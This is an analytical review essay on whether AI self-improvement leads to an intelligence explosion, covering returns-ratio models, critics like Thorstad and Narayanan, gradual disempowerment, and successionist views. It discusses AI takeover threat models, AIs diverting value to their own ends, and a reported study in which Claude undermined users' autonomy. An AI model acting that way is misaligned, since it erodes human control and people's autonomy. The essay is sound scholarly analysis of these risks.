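The reply is that high stakes alone are not a reason to act. The alien story has no known mechanism and no evidence. It is just as easy to imagine aliens who destroy planets that go quiet, so the story gives no reason to choose either course. An intelligence explosion has a mechanism that researchers can model, and part of the process has begun. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI was completing 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision.

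This shows that an explosion deserves attention. How much depends on its probability, which the paper does not estimate and sceptics such as Thorstad dispute.

The disagreement matters less for the measures that are easiest to adopt. The GovAI paper recommends that companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems improve, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI. Those figures would improve estimates of r, so sceptics should want them too. Governments would prepare the more demanding measures now and activate them only as evidence emerged. These include limits on how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period, and rules that confine some automated research to computers without internet access.

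Precautions carry risks as well. The authors warn that badly written rules could let a government slow down every company except the one it favours, and delay would postpone medical cures and other benefits. They also admit that an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely, which is a problem for a plan that depends on noticing when one starts.

### Whether people can slow it down

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), thinks the risks of AI development depend heavily on what developers and governments choose to do, and that the right choices can make them very small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster.

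His company provided a small test of this. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Amodei announces that Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and calls it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway.

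Even taken at face value, the delay may achieve very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so better methods can be ready when pretraining starts.

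Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research on more capable ones. The group's model predicts that if the company kept this up throughout, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Unlike a late training run, which causes a single delay, a waiting period lengthens the generation time and so causes a delay in every round. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model.

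So a company can choose to slow down, but a slowdown this small barely changes the date. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiated one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks small. He also complains that Anthropic's own racing pushes its competitors to race. Amodei welcomes American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would not slow development.

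## The view that the explosion argument is weak

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how to slow an intelligence explosion, but Thorstad doubts that one will happen. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to human intelligence. He disputes the claim that AI will then go through a long period of accelerating growth and far surpass people.

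### How much growth the argument needs

Thorstad attacks the hypothesis that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Even exponential growth is often too slow for this. A thousandfold gain in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years. Defenders of the hypothesis therefore usually assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and intelligence becomes infinite on a finite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

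People have wrongly extrapolated curves like this before. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model from 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad calls an intelligence explosion an extraordinary claim, meaning one that has a low probability before anyone looks at the specific evidence. Its defenders must therefore give many excellent reasons to expect such growth, not just show that nothing rules it out.

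A commenter on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that condenses the paper, replies that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the very long run, so further hyperbolic growth would not be extraordinary. This doesn't help much, because population growth was part of that long-run pattern and has already slowed. A better reply is that an explosion doesn't require growth to become infinite, so Thorstad is attacking a stronger claim than the argument needs. Forethought's mathematical analysis describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

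Another commenter asked why the growth would have to be sustained. Someone in the thread answered that a short burst would resemble population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The commenter replied that the break comes when people stop being the smartest agents in the world, however long growth continues afterwards. That seems right for AI risk, since an AI might not need to be a thousand times as intelligent as people to take control from them. The burden of proof is a good reason to start with a low probability for the claim, but a less ambitious version should start with a higher one, and evidence can raise either.

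### Why growth might slow

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are warier and live in deeper water. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Replacing the researchers with AI would not make the remaining problems easier.

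Another of his examples suggests the opposite, though. Between 1971 and 2014, the chip industry needed an eighteen-fold increase in research effort to keep doubling the capacity of chips every two years. That is about 21 doublings, so each one took only about 15 per cent more effort than the last. If AI systems running on those chips had done the research, and each doubling of capacity had doubled the research effort, effort would have grown much faster than difficulty. Progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

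Chips are an imperfect guide to AI software, and building chip factories would have slowed the loop. But the example shows that an explosion can happen even if ideas become harder to find. The fishing argument makes an explosion less likely, but rules it out only if the returns ratio, r, is below 1. Part of the GovAI paper's range for r is below 1.

Bottlenecks are another problem for the argument. Thorstad borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues: if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Self-improvement might have similar bottlenecks, since mines, factories and power stations take time to build and some algorithms may already be close to the best possible.

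But ten times as fast would still be an explosion, and is about the pace at the end of the GovAI calculation. If engineers could speed up only half of the process, the whole could never become more than twice as fast, and there would be no explosion. So whether there is an explosion depends on how much of the process they can't speed up, and computing power for experiments is the main candidate for that part. Thorstad overstates the point when he concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an explosion, because his argument shows only that it would slow one.

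Physical limits are more certain but less damaging to the argument. The best transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Growth must therefore stop somewhere, but not necessarily near the human level. The human brain uses about as much power as a dim light bulb, so today's computers are probably a long way from the limits of physics.

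Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each case, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

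The same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs are rated in Elo points, and a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent. With an 800-point lead, the ratio is about a hundred to one. So if a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against its original version improve exponentially. There is no particular reason to prefer either scale as a measure of intelligence.

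The commenter who raised the long-run growth of the economy would count research work instead of measuring intelligence. If investment in AI makes a year of a researcher's work cheaper fast enough, the amount of research could explode, and AI could do orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than people. The commenter admits that this doesn't show that any AI would be orders of magnitude smarter than a person. Thorstad's objection defeats the inference from faster chips to equally fast growth in intelligence, but it barely weakens this economic version of the argument.

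### Turing and the Library of Congress

Thorstad also finds that parts of Chalmers's and Bostrom's defence of an explosion just restate the claim they are meant to support. Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis to hold through many generations of AI. He says that a 10 per cent gain in ability would probably lead to a gain of much more than 10 per cent in the next generation, but this only restates the thesis. As evidence, he says that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet it allowed Turing to design a computer when the average human could design nothing of importance.

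This is one example from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so it provides little evidence about the twentieth round of self-improvement. Thorstad adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design things. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. If the comparison is only about design ability, there is no obvious reason to call the difference small, and it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything.

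Bostrom gives five reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. Three are that an AI could absorb a library, that it could run on more computers, and that engineers might quickly improve the first computer emulation of a human brain. Thorstad thinks these are plausible but don't support much. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, for example, and its contents have "only taken us so far". (But no single person has read it all, so an AI that had might connect findings that nobody had put together.) The other two reasons are that one clever software insight could produce superintelligence, and that AI could improve itself rapidly once its general reasoning was good enough. Thorstad calls these restatements of the "core hope", because they describe an explosion without giving evidence that it would happen.

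Bostrom's hyperbolic model also requires recalcitrance to halve whenever intelligence doubles. To justify this, he supposes that AI's capacity has doubled every 18 months while the effort going into it stayed roughly constant. But the effort going into chips rose eighteen-fold, so hardware was becoming harder to improve.

Thorstad is right that neither defence establishes an explosion. But a bad argument for a conclusion isn't evidence that the conclusion is false, and the GovAI paper argues from historical estimates of r, which neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had.

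Without an explosion, it is also harder to argue that AI will cause a catastrophe. If AI improves slowly, rivals have time to compete with the leader and people have time to react. A less powerful AI would also need some way to do enough damage, and Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. These points make the later steps of the argument less likely but don't refute them, because a superintelligence that arrived slowly could still have aims that would be fatal to humans.

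### Intelligence without power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that superhuman abilities would give an AI control, however quickly it acquired them. They call AI "normal" because they think that people can keep control of it as a tool, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest economic and social effects will take decades. The word doesn't imply that AI is trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

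Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a new AI method from the products that companies build with it, and both from adoption. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model (an invention) that a company turns into a legal research tool (an innovation). Law firms then have to adopt the tool, which may require them to change how they work. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. They also report that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day.

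Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they argue that the word "intelligence" conflates the two. An AI might be extremely good at solving problems but lack the money, equipment or legal authority to act on its solutions. People get much of their power from tools, including AI. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objects that there is no reason evolution would have brought humans to the upper limit of forecasting ability. They answer that biology doesn't fix human ability, and that a trained team with simple software can already forecast almost as accurately as the available data allow.

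Slow adoption is a weak objection to an explosion because the explosion would begin inside AI companies, which don't have to wait for law firms to buy a model before using it for research. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, makes the broader point that a technology can spread slowly and still transform human life more than any before it, though it says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

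Narayanan and Kapoor answer that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because an AI can't overcome the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems by improving its own design. The obstacles to deployment are mostly outside the laboratory, so they affect whether AI becomes dominant. Obstacles to building, such as a shortage of chips, affect the explosion itself, and this part of the objection is the same as Thorstad's point about bottlenecks.

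They have also softened their position. In the 2025 guide they said their framework would hold even if AI began improving itself, but admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement was achieved. They also thought AI researchers were "nowhere close" to achieving it. By July 2026, Narayanan was saying in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He thinks people should take that possibility seriously, though he isn't very worried about it and doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. This revision is sensible, but a framework that holds unless there is an explosion can't be evidence that there won't be one.

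The revision still separates capability from power, and this was also the theme of Narayanan's October 2026 appearance on The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power*. This separation makes it less likely that an explosion would lead to dominance but doesn't rule it out, since people may hand power to AI systems or the systems may find ways to acquire it.

### Tools, knowledge and experiments

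Jebari and Lundborg (2018) drew an earlier version of this distinction in *The intelligence explosion revisited*. They define intelligence as an individual's cognitive capacity, and "techne" as a more general ability to solve problems, including by using technology. Human intelligence has hardly changed over recorded history, but human techne has improved enormously. An engineer today can build a radio that an equally clever person in ancient Rome could not, because the engineer can use centuries of discoveries and buy parts that other people have made.

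Jebari and Lundborg add that people differ more in techne than in intelligence. Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect an AI to pass quickly through the human range of intelligence because they think that range is narrow. If techne is what matters, and its human range is wide, machines should take longer to cross it. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that the transition would probably be prolonged rather than explosive, and that human organisations could control AI.

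The distinction is a good one, but AI doesn't have to rebuild human techne from nothing. Language models learn from a large part of what people have written down, and they can already use software that people made. Techne spreads slowly among people because each person has to learn it, whereas a company can copy a trained AI in moments. So the objection shows that raw intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, but it only lowers the probability that AI would quickly acquire the tools and knowledge it needs.

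Some knowledge isn't written down anywhere, and getting it requires experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models how much intelligence helps with this. An agent chooses an idea to test from a pool in which a share q of the ideas would work. A more intelligent agent picks the best idea with probability H and otherwise picks at random. A less intelligent one does the same with a lower probability, L. The more intelligent agent then finds its next success sooner by a factor of

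(H + (1 − H)q) ÷ (L + (1 − L)q)

Suppose that H is 1, so the agent always picks the best idea, and L is 0.1. The perfect agent is only 1.8 times as fast if half the ideas would work, because guessing then works fairly well, but nearly ten times as fast if almost none would. It can never be more than ten times as fast, and its tests take as long as anyone else's. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect agent needed 9.4 units of time to make every available discovery in a digital setting, but 902 in a physical one where each test took 100 times as long.

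The tenfold limit is less impressive than it looks, because it comes directly from setting L at 0.1 and would be a hundredfold with L at 0.01. The simulated agents also test one idea at a time from a list they are given. A real laboratory could run thousands of tests at once, and a cleverer researcher might design one experiment that settled many questions. Still, more thinking does not make a cell culture grow faster, which is a serious objection to stories in which an AI invents world-changing physical technology within days. Luuk accepts that the limits are weaker in purely digital fields. Much of AI research is digital, so his argument counts more against rapid dominance than against the explosion.

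### Sixty years without an explosion

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) objects on empirical grounds that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good's paper. He says that no AI has shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement, and that every experiment designed to produce it has levelled off after one or two cycles. He adds that people made all the major breakthroughs in AI architecture from 2023 to 2025, and that progress has followed smooth trends without a takeoff while becoming more expensive. He also describes current models as "narrow".

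The paper is dated 30 November 2025, and some of its claims were outdated within a year. "Narrow" became hard to defend in November 2026, when Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The claim about one or two cycles no longer holds either. According to the newsletter post *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026), the company Weco AI had one AI agent rewrite another, a research agent, through seven versions in eight days without human help. The result beat two years of tuning by hand, though seven versions are still far from open-ended self-improvement. The smooth trend also ended in 2026, when OpenAI's base models began improving much faster.

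El Louadi's central claim has held up better. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement, and that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers. But it also found that parts of the loop were emerging, with AI starting to automate research and make original discoveries. Anthropic expects that self-improving systems "could arrive before most institutions are prepared" (quoted in Der Spiegel, 2026).

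Two of El Louadi's graphs were weak evidence even in 2025. One shows AI improving along a straight line, with no sign of a take-off. El Louadi calculated that line from the growth in computing power rather than from test results, using a formula that assumes smooth improvement, so it would have looked straight even if AI had taken off. The other shows research spending rising from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. Test scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit.

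Counting from 1965 is also a problem. In Good's argument, an explosion begins only once machines can design better machines, and for nearly all of those sixty years they couldn't. Nobody had seen a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction before Fermi's pile, but that was poor evidence about what would happen in a large enough pile of uranium. The long wait does count against anyone who, like Good, predicted an explosion by a date that has passed, but it is much weaker evidence about AI that can do research.

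El Louadi also argues that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already visible, such as job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. That may be true, and it would be a reason to spend more effort on those harms, but it isn't evidence against an explosion. He concedes that data up to 2025 don't rule out a future acceleration, and recommends assigning a low probability to a near-term catastrophe from superintelligence.

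Some people who doubt that an explosion is close no longer think it very unlikely. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Ege Erdil, a sceptic about short timelines, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for what he expected to be a debate, but he found that they agreed on a lot (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Yet Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent, and both think the world needs a plan in either case.

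## The view that humans could disappear without an explosion

Even if there is never an intelligence explosion, and AI can't do all human work until 2040 (Erdil's median date), people could still lose control of their future, according to Jan Kulveit and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) calls it the "anchor paper" on the subject. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, explained the argument in a long interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

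On this view, economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture dies out if all its members starve. AI would weaken the pressure to serve people by replacing them in one role after another. No AI would have to seize power or disobey anyone. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call such risks systemic because they come from how AI fits into society.

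### A state that no longer needs its people

Duvenaud points to Prussia, which started educating its population in the 1700s because armies of ordinary men with muskets had become more effective than knights and poorly armed peasants. The elite disliked the change, but competition with other states left them little choice. Later, freedom and private property proved to be the best way to achieve economic growth. If states came to treat people well because they needed them, they could become less generous once they no longer do.

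Suppose AI gradually learns to do every job in a democracy. Wages disappear, and the government gets its revenue from the companies that run the AI. It no longer loses money when its citizens are ill or badly educated. Most people live on state payments, so the main way to get richer is to campaign for a bigger share, and they have plenty of time to do it. Duvenaud thinks the government would find the constant campaigning intolerable and start to restrict it.

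The citizens would find it hard to fight back. During the Covid pandemic, Canadian truckers protested a vaccine requirement by driving to the capital and honking their horns for weeks. People who had lost their jobs and trucks couldn't protest that way, and they couldn't disrupt anything by going on strike. The GovAI paper warns that a coup would also be easier, since plotters with a robot army would only need administrator access. Elections might continue, but Duvenaud expects voters to keep choosing politicians who promise to protect jobs and keep people in charge, and to find each time that the politicians can't do so without falling behind other countries.

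He uses oil states as a present-day comparison. The Saudi government gets most of its wealth from oil rather than from its people's work. It gives comfortable posts to a privileged class, who risk losing them if they cause trouble. Norway also has oil, but it already had a strong democratic government that could commit to sharing the money. So a state that can do without its people's labour doesn't have to neglect them, at least if it has good institutions beforehand. Norway is only a partial test, though, since it still needs people for nearly everything else.

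Being needed also protects people less than Duvenaud suggests when he says that life "can only get so bad when you're needed". His own example of the worst case is Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge killed around a fifth of the population while depending on the rest to grow rice.

### Why nobody would stop

People might hand over control even if they all preferred to keep it. Once machines perform surgery more safely than humans do, for example, a hospital that insists on human surgeons puts its patients at greater risk. Economists argue that there is always some wage at which a person is worth hiring, but Duvenaud answers that supervising people could cost more than their work is worth, just as companies wouldn't want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour.

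Suppose two rival companies both want people to keep making the important decisions. If only one puts AI in charge, it works faster and takes the other's customers. Each company therefore does better by handing over control, whatever the other does, and both end up in a situation neither wanted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and two countries deciding whether to automate their armies face the same one. Good advice doesn't solve the problem, because an AI adviser could explain it to both companies without changing either one's incentives. Duvenaud's everyday example is clickbait. Viewers often regret the time they spend on it, and its creators know what they are doing, but any creator who switches to long educational videos loses viewers.

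Cultural change could make the handover easier. Groups with self-destructive beliefs used to die out or adopt better ones. Duvenaud mentions the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. If machines did all the work, beliefs that were bad for people would no longer make a society poorer or weaker, so they could spread further. People may also come to side with the machines. When OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o in 2025, many users were so attached to it that the company couldn't ignore their protests. Duvenaud admits that this wasn't disempowerment, since the users got what they wanted, but it shows how people could come to campaign for AIs to have more resources.

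There is little direct evidence that the process has begun. Collins's list includes work by Sharma and colleagues (2026), who found signs in conversations with Claude that it was undermining users' autonomy. The potential for this also appeared to be growing. However, individuals relying too much on a chatbot is still far from humanity losing control of its future.

### Property, votes and AI advisers

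Tom Davidson gives the most detailed criticism of this view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025). He accepts that people would stop earning wages, but argues that AIs' earnings would go to the people who own the companies, because AIs own nothing by default. Those people could have AIs invest the money for them. If AIs did start to earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent and give the proceeds to people. Davidson still expects a dangerous concentration of wealth and power, but among humans rather than AIs.

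Duvenaud thinks ownership is fragile when the owners contribute nothing and don't understand what they own. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy had land and political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. At the time of his 2025 interview, several of the biggest AI companies were private, so ordinary people couldn't buy shares in them directly. Unlike a worker who loses her savings, someone who lives entirely on investments has no wages to fall back on if the state stops protecting them. He concedes, though, that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't collect a small rent forever. The aristocrats show how owners can lose influence, but by his account they ended up only a little poorer.

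Formal authority can fade in a similar way. In the comments on Davidson's post, one of the paper's authors points out that the British government still does many things in the king's name, though the king has little say in them. Another commenter objects that kings lost their power through open conflict rather than quiet drift. Charles I was executed after he went against Parliament, and James II was overthrown. The objection seems to be a fair test of the analogy, because monarchs knew what they were losing and fought over it.

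Davidson also expects leaders to have truthful and very capable AI advisers, who would warn them if they were about to lose control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so few parties would need to agree. They would also be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation can last because each side can punish the other for cheating. He guesses that if researchers learn to align AI, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

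*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a post by one of the paper's authors, argues that giving everyone a loyal AI would not be enough to keep ordinary citizens from losing power. Companies and governments would get AIs too, and could pay for better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces an expensive legal team, but its lawyers are human, and a clever opponent can outwit them. A cheap AI might have no chance against the best one money can buy. A company's AIs can also follow a single strategy, while the citizens' AIs serve millions of people who want different things. The post concludes that personal AIs would help a little, but that people would also need a state committed to empowering them.

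This answer is good for citizens but weaker for presidents and chief executives. Davidson asks why they would let a government's AI serve the state instead of them. The reply in the comments is that an AI loyal to the institution would leave officials rubber-stamping its decisions, while an AI loyal to the president would make the president a dictator. Both would be terrible for most people, but under a dictator a human is still in charge. The gradual route therefore explains how most people could lose power more convincingly than it explains how everyone could.

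Davidson also tried to build the best case for the other side. His scenario has about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, and anyone who wants to compete must use AIs that divert more than 99 per cent of the value they create to their own purposes. People adopt ideologies that excuse this, and companies stop offering AIs that tell unwelcome truths. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, but it depends on AI that is somewhat misaligned. He found it harder to believe that everyone would die, because people would try hard to prevent it.

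### Whether people would notice in time

Davidson worries less about this problem than about a sudden takeover, partly because a slow problem gives people time to study it and respond. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, adds that people would fight back. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes matters worse. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers threatened by AI are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and American screenwriters have already bargained and gone on strike over the use of AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide slide less likely.

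But power looms and threshing machines spread anyway, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the revolts was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts. If Duvenaud is right about why states listen to people, resistance has to succeed while human labour is still valuable. He describes a race between people's declining influence and the world's growing ability to coordinate, and doesn't claim to know which will win.

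Reversing the change could also be difficult because people might no longer have the skills to take over. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains that when machines do the routine work and people handle only the emergencies, the people get less practice for the emergencies. After twenty years of government by AI, few officials might still know how to govern.

Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth and peaceful decline less plausible. He expects serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives, but he doesn't predict that resistance would end well.

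### Those who would welcome replacement

Some people accept that machines will replace humanity and don't regard it as a disaster. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a world in which the human race has been usurped by "its own artificial progeny", and called this future "not oblivion". In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, archived by Elon University, he said that people could build "robot children" suited to the new conditions. In Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he proposed taxing automated companies to pay for pensions and gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. Everyone would then depend entirely on payments from an economy that could run without their work, a position that Duvenaud considers dangerous.

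Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told Patel that succession to AI or to AI-augmented humans is inevitable. He argues that humanity has no unified government or shared view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. None of these premises requires an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the last premise when they separate intelligence from power. The first premise describes how people behave now, which they could change, so "inevitable" is too strong.

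Sutton thinks "we should be proud" of designing our successors, and warns against feeling entitled to a good future because we were here first. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*, he wants people to face AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring. Patel answered that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand the future to them.

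A simpler objection is that Moravec and Sutton can accept replacement for themselves but have no right to accept it for other people. Sutton nearly concedes this when he says that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". Billions of people have not agreed to be replaced, and many of them have children. Duvenaud says that he could contemplate another race running the Earth in a thousand years until he asked himself on which day his own descendants would starve or be replaced.

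Duvenaud adds that people who stay in control can still decide to create worthy successors, whereas competition would select whatever grows fastest. Communication and memory would probably survive because they are useful to any intelligent being, but children's laughter and particular human languages might not. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that people might instead keep control forever and mistreat AIs that had feelings and preferences. Duvenaud replied that AIs shaped by competition might treat weaker AIs just as badly. His reply is a reason to doubt that handing over control would prevent mistreatment, but people who kept control might still mistreat AIs.

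### If there is no explosion

The gradual route doesn't require an intelligence explosion, a single dominant AI, or an AI that is indifferent to human survival, but it does require much more automation. An explosion could begin with AI that is good only at AI research, whereas a state needs its people until machines replace nearly all of its workers and soldiers. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would therefore delay the gradual route considerably. Their distinction between capability and power is less reassuring here, because people would give AI that power themselves.

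People could lose power without going extinct. But Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks they would be unlikely to survive disempowerment for long, and Duvenaud fears that they would eventually have to compete with machines for land or energy. Duvenaud also thinks the most likely course is a mixture, in which people's control of the state weakens gradually until someone suddenly seizes power. Proof that the returns ratio, r, is below 1 would be strong evidence against a software-driven explosion, but AI could still take over people's work in the decades that followed.

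## When AI improving AI speeds up and when it fades

People have been improving AI software for decades, so researchers can estimate the returns ratio, r, without waiting for AI to take over the work. But the estimates make sense only together with the model behind them. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, introduce that model with a story about AI researchers who write papers. (Tom Davidson is also the critic of the gradual disempowerment argument.)

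Suppose a computer can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough good ideas to make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same computer can run two researchers. The easy ideas are now gone, and the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers doubles each time, because the number of papers needed triples.

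Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes three papers and about six weeks, and the third takes four and a half papers and about five weeks. If nothing interrupted this, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the number of researchers doubles each time. Progress therefore speeds up if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two with each doubling, and slows down if it grows by more.

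### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published a general version of this model in 1995, to describe how new ideas drive economic growth:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which here means the efficiency of AI software. L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is. λ allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

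growth rate = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

Each time A doubles, the growth rate a fixed team can achieve halves if β is 1 and falls by 29 per cent if β is 0.5. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore always slows in this model. Jones suggested that growth had continued because better technology supported a larger population, which supplied more researchers.

AI researchers can multiply much faster than that. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is the available computing power, C, times the efficiency of the software, A. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

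growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, everything in front of A is constant. Growth then speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. The GovAI paper's formula is this one with the constants combined.

The equation also gives a way to measure r while people still do the research. The growth rate stays steady only if L^λ rises at the same rate as A^β, which means A doubles λ/β times each time L doubles. So if progress has been steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

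The notation can be confusing because *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β rather than for the returns ratio. The two pass 1 at the same point, but their values can differ elsewhere.

The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them, because each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 1.2 and β is 1, the ratio is 1.2 and each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the last. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, the ratio is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 97 per cent as long as the last, so progress barely accelerates.

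### Close to the threshold

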